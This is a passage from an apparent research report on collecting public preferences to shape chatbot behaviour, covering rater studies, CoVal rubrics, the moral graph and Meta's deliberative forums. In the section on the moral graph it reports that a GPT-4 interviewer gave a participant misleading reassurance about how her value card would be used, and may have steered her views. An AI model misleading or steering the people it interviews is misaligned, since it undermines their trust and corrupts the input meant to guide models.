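To measure the effect on training, the researchers took PRISM's prompts and replaced its human raters with a version of GPT-4o that always favoured one chosen value. Such a consistent rater adds little noise to the data, so if a model fails to learn the preference, the problem is probably the answers being rated. The researchers compared three ways of producing those answers. For a small Llama model trained with DPO, the table shows how often the trained model expressed the chosen value more than the original did. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

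| Value the rater wanted | One model, separate answers | PRISM's 21 models | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Drawing the answers from 21 models helped surprisingly little, because different companies' models tend to have similar defaults. One model writing varied answers did better than PRISM's 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The same GPT-4o judge chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the test shows that models learned the judge's idea of tradition, which may differ from a religious person's.

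The method also relies on a model to write the options, so raters cannot choose a view that the model left out. Almost half of the sets still lacked a survival answer. In an earlier pilot with about 200 people in each country, the researchers let participants write the answers they wanted, which is slower but avoids the problem.

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 contracted annotators in the same five countries. They count 27,172 comparisons in PRISM. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators were told to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

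These annotators are a different group from the people in the YouGov survey, and they are less representative. Many of those over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, which made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. In India, 69% of annotators were men and 74% were under 35. The researchers picked out a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries on age, sex and ethnicity, but they could not also match education. The dataset therefore improves on earlier ones more through what it showed annotators than through its choice of annotators. The gains in the table come from the simulated rater, and the researchers leave testing the effects of training on Community Alignment itself to later work.

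### Where to spend the effort

Developers should first consider which answers people are shown, because no choice of raters or method of processing their ratings can make up for a missing option. This problem is also easy to fix. Before paying any raters, a developer can read a few dozen sets of answers and check that the answers in each set differ on the value in dispute.

In Ali and colleagues' experiment, how the ratings were processed had a larger effect than who gave them, and keeping every individual rating takes almost no extra work once people have given them. But neither can substitute for the other. A finer scale or a better training method changed how far the models moved towards less toxicity, a direction that most raters presumably favoured. On a question such as whether to mention God to a grieving person, the raters decide which way the model moves.

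Zhang and colleagues' simulations show that the choice of rater can have a large effect on a model's values. With the same prompts and the same varied answers, a rater who always preferred traditional answers made the model more traditional, and one with the opposite preference made it more secular. Real demographic groups are much less uniform. Men's and women's views overlapped heavily in Ali and colleagues' data, and country made little difference in either study. A developer who balanced a sample by sex and nationality but recruited only secular people would therefore have gained very little. For contested questions, it matters more that the sample covers the range of religious and political views, which few panels check.

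Most of the direct evidence that real groups of raters produce different models still comes from one experiment, which used small models and covered a single subject. Community Alignment would allow a better experiment because it records annotators' political leanings and has many people's judgements of the same answers. Researchers could train one model on the choices of left-leaning annotators and another on those of right-leaning ones, then ask people from both groups which model they would rather use.

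## What to ask people about a model's behaviour

Most studies ask people to choose between a model's answers or rate them. This is quick, but it doesn't record people's reasons.

Suppose a developer shows people four answers to the question about basic income and the US economy. One argues for the policy, one argues against it, and one declines to discuss it. The fourth sets out both sides and ends by saying that results from trials are mildly encouraging. Maria and Tom both rank the fourth answer first and rank the other three identically. Maria wants answers that inform people without steering them, and she chose the fourth because it steers less than the other informative answers. She would still delete its final sentence. Tom chose the same answer because of that sentence, which he would make firmer, since he wants answers that show where the evidence points.

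A developer with only the two rankings would know which answer did best, but not whether to cut or strengthen the final sentence, even if another 1,000 people ranked the same four answers.

### Preferences, reasons, principles and values

A study can collect at least four kinds of information about what people want. A preference is a judgement that one answer is better than another. A reason is the feature of an answer that led someone to prefer it. A principle is a rule that covers many prompts. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, which their principles serve.

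| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The two-sided answer comes first | The two-sided answer comes first |
| Reason | It mostly leaves readers to decide | It tells readers what the trials found |
| Principle | Models should not take sides on political questions | Models should draw a conclusion when the evidence supports one |
| Value | People making up their own minds | Honesty, even when it is unwelcome |

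A developer could use Maria's reason to write a better answer to the same prompt. Her principle would also guide the developer on immigration or gun control, but general wording can make it harder to tell good answers from bad ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared criteria that people had written for individual questions with broader ones, using language models as judges. The judges often marked good and bad answers alike as meeting the broad criteria, which produced many ties. They were better at picking out the good answer when they used the specific criteria.

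Values are most useful when principles conflict or nobody foresaw the situation. Like Maria, Tom might care most about people making up their own minds, but think they can't do so without hearing what the trials found. Their dispute would then be partly about what helps people think for themselves, which a developer could test.

The word "value" is ambiguous. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. On this definition, "pro-choice" is a rule rather than a value, and "freedom" is too vague to show what a person would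 look for in an answer.

### Guessing reasons from choices

Developers already have large collections of people's choices between answers, so it would be convenient if a language model could work out the reasons behind them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested a method that attempts this. A model reads pairs of answers, with people's choices marked, and proposes principles that would explain those choices. A model then uses these principles to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

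Across three datasets, including PRISM, the predictions were correct about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But different procedures could produce quite different lists that predicted the choices equally well, so predicting well does not show that a list contains people's actual reasons.

The lists also left much of the decision to whoever applied them. Giving a model the whole list as a guide produced the same answer as counting one vote for each principle only 73% of the time. When asked which answer a principle favoured, different models also agreed 73% of the time, while a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Rewriting the weaker principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78% but improved the predictions by only about one percentage point.

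A developer that wants to know Maria's reason would therefore do better to ask her. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but the developer can check by showing Maria the same answer without its final sentence. If she is right about her reason, she should prefer the shorter version.

### How CoVal collects reasons

OpenAI's CoVal (short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics"), released in January 2026, collects reasons alongside rankings. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for judging an answer to a given prompt.

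Hitzig and colleagues based their prompts on parts of the Model Spec where people could reasonably disagree, such as those on objectivity, empathy and erotica. A language model listed different views of the ideal answer to each prompt and wrote answers to match, so participants could choose between answers that really differed.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries each judged up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and then rated six criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant a model should do what the criterion described, and a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so. The size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. OpenAI used the same participants' judgements to revise its Model Spec.

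Language models then removed criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or impossible to apply, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which the researchers used to build two rubrics for each prompt.

The full rubric keeps all the remaining criteria, even those that contradict one another, and does not correct the participants' spelling or grammar. It has 15.4 criteria on average. For basic income, they include giving arguments on both sides, explaining where the idea came from and taking seriously the possibility that people would work less. Another is to stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence that the policy would help or harm the economy. This criterion might satisfy both Maria and Tom.

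To produce the core rubric, a language model, with human review, rewrites every criterion as something an answer should do, merges duplicates, and selects up to four compatible criteria with high ratings. About 95% of prompts end up with four. For basic income, an answer should cite evidence from trials and research, present the pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion, avoid implying that poorer people are lazy, and discuss the effects on work.

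The core rubric omits the condition about overwhelming evidence. A developer working from the rubric would know to present both sides today, but not what to do if new trials settled the question.

### Turning criteria into a score

The researchers use the full rubric to score answers. If an answer meets a criterion that n people rated, the criterion contributes:

contribution = mean rating × n^(1/4)

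The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest total that any answer could achieve. Here is a small example for basic income, with invented ratings:

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives arguments for and against | +8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = +16 |
| Explains where the idea came from | +6 | 1 | 6 × 1 = +6 |
| Hints that poorer people are lazy | −7 | 16 | −7 × 2 = −14 |

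The best answer meets the first two criteria and avoids the third, which earns 22 points. An answer that gives both sides but doesn't explain the history scores 16/22, or 0.73. One that does both but also hints that poorer people are lazy scores (16 + 6 − 14)/22, or 0.36.

Because of the fourth root, each extra rater adds less weight than the last, so 16 people have only twice the weight of one. A single participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 has as much influence on the score as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5. The mean also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, the same as a criterion nobody cares about.

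The core score is the share of the core criteria that an answer meets. Hitzig and colleagues present both scores as experimental and warn against treating them as a measure of quality. A model trained to maximise them could learn to write long answers that tick off every item.

### How well the scores predict choices

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, a language model wrote two revisions of the answer that participants had ranked highest. In one, it incorporated up to three criteria from the full rubric. In the other, it made the same number of rounds of general improvements without using the rubric. Then 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries, 982 people in total, ranked the three answers.

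When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This was true of both rubrics, and of both new and returning participants. The scores better predicted the crowd's overall ordering, which the researchers calculated by averaging the position participants gave each answer. The full rubric put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core rubric 76%.

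To judge these figures, it helps to consider how often raters agree with one another. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the same answer in every pair. Two people picked at random would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). No single score could predict more than 70% of individual choices, because the other 30% of people disagree with the majority. A score that matched the majority on 75% of pairs would predict this share of individual choices:

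0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Real splits vary between prompts, but the example shows that a score can match the majority fairly well and still be wrong about two people in five. Under these assumptions, a rubric would predict a person's choices slightly better than another participant's choices would. A perfect rubric would be only ten percentage points more accurate, and its remaining errors would come from genuine disagreement between people.

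The 75% may not hold for other kinds of answer. On the original four answers to each prompt, the full rubric matched the crowd's ordering on only 61% of pairs and the core rubric on 58%. Those answers varied more in their scores, and larger gaps generally made people's choices easier to predict, so one might have expected a higher figure. The researchers caution that the two sets of answers are too different for a simple comparison.

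Asking people for reasons also did not predict individual choices better than the 65% that Clifford and colleagues achieved by guessing at principles, although the two studies used different data. CoVal's advantage is that a developer can see the criteria behind a score and dispute them. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 met all four core criteria, while another met only two because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love or supply a short script with ways to start the conversation. If people had only ranked the two answers, a developer might have concluded that they liked the first for its length. With the criteria, anyone who thinks a model should not tell parents what to say about love can remove that criterion and recalculate the scores.

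### Whose reasons reach the summary

The same prompt shows a weakness of the core rubric. One criterion is that the answer should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Another is that it should keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would be unlikely to consider the first criterion neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubric often reflects their participants' dominant views, because it keeps the highest-rated criteria.

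It can also hide a disagreement. Participants on average wanted the response to the manager who does not want to hire women to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds the manager. An answer could hardly do both, and the core rubric includes neither. It requires the model to warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, describe the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertisements. These are sensible instructions, but a developer still has to decide whether the model should tell the manager that discrimination is wrong.

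*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models trained to predict each person's judgements separately were less accurate for people who agreed less with others, so this approach may not protect people with unusual views. Having more training examples from a person made no significant difference. For now, a developer is safer keeping the full rubric and reporting scores for different groups, which the CoVal researchers also suggest for contested prompts.

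Another limit of CoVal is that, as OpenAI notes, participants judged each behaviour in isolation. Someone deciding whether a model should write erotica, for example, did not have to weigh this against children's safety. It is hard to tell from a list of reasons which one should take priority when they conflict.

### The moral graph

The moral graph is meant to show how people's values relate to each other. Klingefjord and colleagues developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute, with support from OpenAI, and tried it with 500 Americans recruited through Prolific to match the US population on age, sex and politics.

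Each participant picked one of three prompts. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used at the US Capitol.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. It asked what a model should consider when answering and tried to move the conversation from slogans to what the participant pays attention to when making such choices. If someone stated a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired.

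GPT-4 used the conversation to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. About 97% of participants got a card. When a new card closely matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card instead and asked how well it represented them.

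The next step was to compare the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser.

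In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that their real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more powerful way to reach it. Most participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom, so the graph has an arrow from discipline to curiosity. They also agreed that neither curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment was wiser than the other, so the graph does not rank those two.

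The researchers used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, to find the leading values in each context. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than an arrow from a low-ranked one. If participants judged a third value wiser than curiosity, the earlier judgement that curiosity is wiser than discipline would also raise the third value's score.

The process usually took about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The arrows, each recording a judgement that one value is wiser than another, formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's place on the graph was fair. Participants also rated the process more highly than two comparison groups rated voting on written statements in Polis.

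Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that the graph can be used to find expertise without choosing experts in advance. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22%. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as judgements accumulated, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is promising but narrow, since it concerns one value and one prompt. Most of the 60 people expressed some other value, so the rise of "Informed Autonomy" does not show that the graph reflected the views of people with experience of the decision.

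Participants were about as likely to select a card written for a different prompt (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But if a card from the question about rioters' weapons suits a girl considering an abortion equally well, it may be too general to give much guidance on either.

### When the interviewer shapes the answers

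In this method, GPT-4 asks the questions, writes the cards, helps decide which cards are duplicates and writes the stories. Participants' approval at the end cannot show whether GPT-4 drew out values they already held or gave them new ones.

A transcript in the paper illustrates the objection. A Christian participant first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions about her own life and faith, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users. When she objected again, it told her that the aim was to learn how ChatGPT should interact with her specifically.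 She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

The chatbot's reassurance was misleading, because the study was meant to combine people's values into a shared target for training models. The card also omitted her main claim, that abortion kills someone with a soul. The paper treats statements like hers as ideological and looks for a more personal value beneath them. That may be fair when someone is repeating a slogan, but whether abortion kills a person is the moral question people disagree about. A method that turns her answer into respect for each user's faith will overstate how much people agree.

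The stories raise a similar problem, because the researchers designed them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. GPT-4 could presumably also write a persuasive story about a parent who learns that curiosity achieves little without discipline. If most people approved of that story too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' judgement. The small number of loops is weak evidence against this, since stories that consistently favoured some values over others could also produce a graph with few loops.

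Klingefjord and colleagues reply that people whose first answers were highly ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. This counts against the suspicion that such people felt cheated, but the process may still have changed their views. The researchers accept that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed.

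Evidence from another task partly supports the objection. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by language models swayed people's judgements of how plausible an answer was. All the participants were Americans with at least an undergraduate degree, so a lack of education does not explain the effect. But judging plausibility is different from stating a value, and people may hold firmer views about abortion than about the questions in that study.

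*PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked 599 participants to compare pairs of long answers for leaks of private information. As a safeguard, participants saw a model-written summary of what each answer contained only after they had recorded their choice and explained it in their own words. They could then correct anything they had missed. The model was instructed not to judge the answers.

A study of values could ask people to write down what matters to them before the interview begins, then publish that statement next to the finished card so that others can check whether the card left anything out. CoVal preserves participants' own wording in its full rubric, but its six ready-made criteria may influence what they think of. Asking participants for a reason before showing them those criteria would reduce this risk.

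Researchers can also gather people's views without a chatbot. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that people are often guided by values they cannot put into words, and that typing to a chatbot makes it harder to express them. They asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a diary of occasions when an answer did not fit the situation. In three-hour workshops, the participants then discussed which values had been at risk and used pictures as metaphors for what they wanted to do about it. They mostly described unexpected answers, failures at a task and tactless responses, and seldom abstract ethical violations.

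A developer could not run such workshops with thousands of people, and what participants say can depend on the choice of pictures and who else is in the room. But a few workshops before a large survey could supply criteria for it that neither the developer nor its model would have produced.

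## Asking people after they have learned and discussed

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot to help her write an email to her son's school. She mentions in passing that he hasn't had the measles vaccine because, she says, it causes autism. If a pollster asked whether the chatbot should correct her, many people would say yes straight away. They might not have considered that she didn't ask for a correction, that chatbots get facts wrong too, or that her son's classmates could catch measles from him. After thinking about these points, some of them would change their answer.

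A raw opinion is someone's quick answer to a question, while a considered opinion is what they think after learning about the subject and hearing other people's arguments. Rankings and ratings mostly collect raw opinions. CoVal's participants also gave reasons, but they worked alone and relied on what they already knew.

The difference matters most on subjects that people have never thought about, and chatbot behaviour is often one of them. Before a 2023 forum held by Meta, 23.5% of the American participants said they didn't know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the forum, quotes a participant as saying, "I'd never stopped much before to think about the topic." A developer that acts on raw opinions about such a subject may be acting on guesses.

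### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures considered opinion by surveying people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method. It has seven steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the target population and invite its members to take part.
2. Everyone answers a survey.
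3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, with a moderator who makes sure that everyone can speak.
5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with competing views.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. A control group answers both surveys, but receives no briefing and joins no discussion.

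Organisers need a control group to tell whether an event changed people's views or whether those views would have changed anyway. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from Meta's 2023 forum. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, a proposal that chatbots should draw on a user's past conversations even without telling the user. The American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's average also fell, by nearly 0.4 points, perhaps because of something in the news. The estimated effect of the event was therefore a fall of about 0.6 points.

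### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta said in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that it wanted to learn how people would like models to behave on nuanced topics. It held a forum with Stanford over a weekend that October. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil (336), Germany (402), Spain (414) and the United States (393), and another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Participants met by video, and software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone was abusive. The sample was not strictly random, because YouGov recruited it from its opt-in panels.

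The table gives the percentage of participants in favour of some of the proposals before and after the event.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Tell users in every reply that they are talking to a bot | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
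| Make chatbots humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66 → 73 | 61 → 66 | 68 → 66 | 63 → 67 |
| Limit companionship to friendship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

Support for secretly using past conversations fell everywhere. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the average rating fell significantly more than in the control group. Brazil's difference of 1.1 points was the largest in the whole forum.

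Some of the rises in the table come from undecided people making up their minds. For example, American support for using past conversations, if the user knows about it and can control it, rose by 11 points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 8.

The change in participants' ratings differed significantly from the control group's in 30 of 144 comparisons (36 proposals in each of four countries). Chance alone would produce about seven, so the event had a real effect, but on most proposals it was too small to detect. Germany's results are less certain because five of its eight significant changes were on proposals that participants and controls had already rated differently before the event. In all five, the change closed or reversed the gap, so some of it may be chance differences between the groups disappearing.

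Participants rated most proposals separately, so they could support two that conflict. After the event, 77% of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots to draw perspectives from the country where they were created. But 62% wanted chatbots to cite the user's local media and national organisations even when these contradict the chatbot maker's values, so at least 39% supported both. When a Brazilian uses an American chatbot, the developer may have to choose between the two proposals, and the forum's results offer little guidance on which to follow.

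### Later forums

Meta and Stanford's October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and another 1,033 were in control groups. Views differed considerably between countries. After the discussions, support for agents that remember a user's past behaviour by default was 82.8% in Nigeria and 58.1% in South Africa, according to a conference abstract from the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR).

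Other companies joined in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum of 503 people in the United States and India that involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture by asking about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they didn't want agents to guess it from the user's location or language. The lab planned another round with more companies for 2026.

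Meta held a separate forum that month on AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that among 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that automatically select when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. Many participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be filmed, so people discussing a consumer product can also raise the interests of those who don't use it.

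### What Meta says it changed

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, that the results guided features such as notifications that disclose the use of AI. It says they also influenced its approach to chatbot memory and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents.

Meta would probably have got similar advice from an ordinary survey. Before any discussion, between 67% and 78% of participants in each country already supported chatbots using past conversations if the user knew. Between 61% and 68% wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, the proposal closest to Meta's neutral setting. The average rating of that proposal did not change significantly in any country. As Chang and colleagues point out, it is still useful to know which opinions people hold after hearing counterarguments. This gives a company more confidence in a decision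 even when the decision stays the same.

Meta does not say what it would have done without the forum, so outsiders cannot measure the public's influence. Its accounts of later forums are vaguer about that influence. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists findings but no product changes, and *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says only that product teams receive briefings.

### Letting the public supply the proposals

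*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that starts from the public's own suggestions, unlike a deliberative poll, in which people judge proposals that the organisers wrote. The researchers ran it three times in the United States to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

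Each run began with 200 to 300 people, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific to match the census. On an online platform called Remesh, participants read about the issue, typed their views and voted on other people's replies. Nobody could vote on every reply, so machine-learning models estimated the missing votes. The researchers then looked for replies that bridged groups, meaning that people of different ages, religions, races and politics all supported them. They scored each reply by its support in the group that liked it least:

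b = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the shares of each group that agree. Suppose 80% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 70% of Republicans agree that a chatbot should link to medical sources, while 95%, 80% and 56% agree that it should always correct false claims. The second proposal has the higher average, 77% to 75%, but the first ranks higher because its lowest share is 70%, compared with 56% for the second.

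GPT-4 summarised the top replies, turned them into draft clauses, and rated how strongly a reply supported each clause on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers multiplied this rating by the reply's bridging score. For example, a clause that the assistant should link to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The researchers chose the clauses for the first draft from a list ranked by this score. Experts, including doctors and United Nations staff, suggested improvements, and a second public group gave feedback on the revised text. About 1,000 people then read the policy alongside popular arguments for and against it, and voted.

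Overall support was 75% for the guidelines on medical advice, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars. Support in the least favourable demographic group was between 70% and 75%, depending on the topic. Even the vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, among independents and among Republicans. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, so a developer could afford to repeat the process often.

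These figures show that people found the guidelines acceptable, but not that they preferred them to alternatives, because the vote included none. The lowest score is also uncertain when groups are small. In an opening dialogue with 300 people, a religious minority that made up 5% of the population would have about 15 members, so its score would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

Seeking agreement can also leave the hardest question unanswered. Under one of the vaccine clauses, assistants should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict. Supporters and opponents of vaccination can both accept that, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should correct the mother. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle issues where there is no consensus but somebody must still decide.

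### OpenAI's grant programme

Konya's team and the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the moral graph, were among ten teams that each received $100,000 from OpenAI in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The teams tested different ways for the public to help decide how models should behave.

OpenAI published its lessons in January 2024, in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. Many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single consultation may not stay accurate for long. The teams had trouble reaching people with poor internet access, and some found that participants they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Some participants were nervous about using AI to help write policy and wanted to know where the teams had used it.

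The teams also found it hard to produce one result without hiding disagreement. Every session Konya's team ran included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. The majority outvoted them, and they strongly disagreed with the outcome.

After the programme, OpenAI formed its Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its models.

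### Whether the briefing steers people

Whoever writes a briefing can influence the result by choosing which arguments to include, even if everything in it is true. Stanford's results from Meta's forums give some reason for suspicion. In all ten before-and-after comparisons the lab lists for 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose, by between 1 and 12 points. In 2023, the share who had used a chatbot also rose, by between 7 and 12 points. A company that sells AI would welcome both changes, but they may have innocent causes, since people's fears can fade as they learn more or try a chatbot.

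Other changes were less convenient for Meta. Participants turned against the secret use of past conversations and against glasses that record without being told to. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. These changes are good evidence that the briefings were not simply advertisements. Outside scrutiny also helps. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked whether the materials for the 2025 multi-company forum were balanced.

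Organisers still control the agenda even when the briefing is checked. Participants in the 2023 forum could say how humanlike a chatbot should be, but Meta had chosen the subject and the four countries. In the 2025 forum on glasses, 56.5% of the American participants used a chatbot to ask about the briefing. The lab restricted the chatbot to the approved materials, but advisers could not check every answer in advance.

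A developer could test for steering by giving half of the participants a briefing written by its own staff and the other half one written by its critics. If the two groups reached similar conclusions, it would matter much less who wrote the briefing.

### Who gives up a weekend

YouGov surveyed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum, and about a third of them (5,476) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the rest to the control groups. Of those surveyed, 1,545 people, or about 9%, took part. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests the forum attracted people interested in technology.

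The control groups cannot correct for this, because their members also came from the interested third. They help show what the event changed, but not whether the participants were typical to begin with. YouGov weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, but not by chatbot use.

American chatbot users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to the idea that people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. If 30% of the public had used a chatbot, a sample in which 60% had done so would overstate support by 6 to 9 points.

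Meta says it provides participants with equipment, internet access and childcare if they need them. This helps people who want to take part but otherwise couldn't, though not people who are uninterested. YouGov had also surveyed the roughly 10,900 people who were not interested. If that survey covered the same proposals, comparing their answers with the participants' first answers would show how much the two groups differed. The gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed during the forum, so discussion may reduce the effect of an unbalanced sample, although it can't add the experiences of people who didn't take part.

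### When participants know more than the public

People who have spent a weekend learning about chatbots are no longer typical of the public. Defenders of deliberative polls reply that this is intended, because the survey taken after the weekend estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn.

The gap in knowledge is also smaller than the objection implies, because participants had heard more arguments than most people but had not become experts. The share of American participants who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 34% to 50%. The share who could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work rose from 30% to only 37%.

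The objection is strongest for defaults that protect people who know little about chatbots. After the discussions, the share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself in every reply fell from 34% to 19%. Participants had spent two days thinking about chatbots and were unlikely to mistake one for a person, but a lonely 80-year-old using one for the first time might need the reminder. Here, a developer should look at the survey from before the discussions as well as the one from after, and could test the options on people new to chatbots.

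Konya and colleagues' final vote offers a partial answer. At least three-quarters of voters who had not gone through the whole process accepted the result after a short explanation.

### What a summary leaves out

Discussions among large numbers of people are difficult to organise. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could help by summarising thousands of contributions, which would otherwise require teams of trained staff. Citing earlier research, they also warn that minority views are often under-represented in models' training data and in the summaries models write. They do not test this on discussions about AI, so the size of the problem in a consultation like Konya's is unknown.

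In Konya and colleagues' process, GPT-4 summarised only replies that scored well in every group, so many minority views would not reach it. A view with 90% support among one religious minority and 30% among everyone else would probably be left out, even if GPT-4 summarised the selected replies perfectly. CoVal's core rubric has a similar weakness.

Deliberative polls largely avoid the problem, because their main result is a table of survey answers. Anyone can see that 38% of Americans thought an assistant should be able to give replies that some people find offensive, though more disagreed. But the table can't include an idea that first came up in a small group if no survey question covered it.

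Remesh can also select a small set of replies so that each participant would probably prefer at least one of them to nearly all the other replies. A developer could publish this set and the original replies alongside any summary. It could also show the summary to the people who disagreed with the majority and ask whether it states their view correctly.

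## Combining answers that disagree

Suppose 1,000 people have discussed whether a chatbot helping the mother with her email should correct her belief about the measles vaccine, and they still disagree. To set a default, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many answers into one result.

Every method has a rule for combining answers that disagree, even if nobody chose it. OpenAI had one annotator rank the answers to most InstructGPT prompts, so whoever got the task decided. CoVal averages people's ratings of each criterion, then gives extra weight to criteria with more raters. A staff member who reads survey responses and then writes a principle also applies a rule, but nobody else can see it.

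### The voting rule inside preference training

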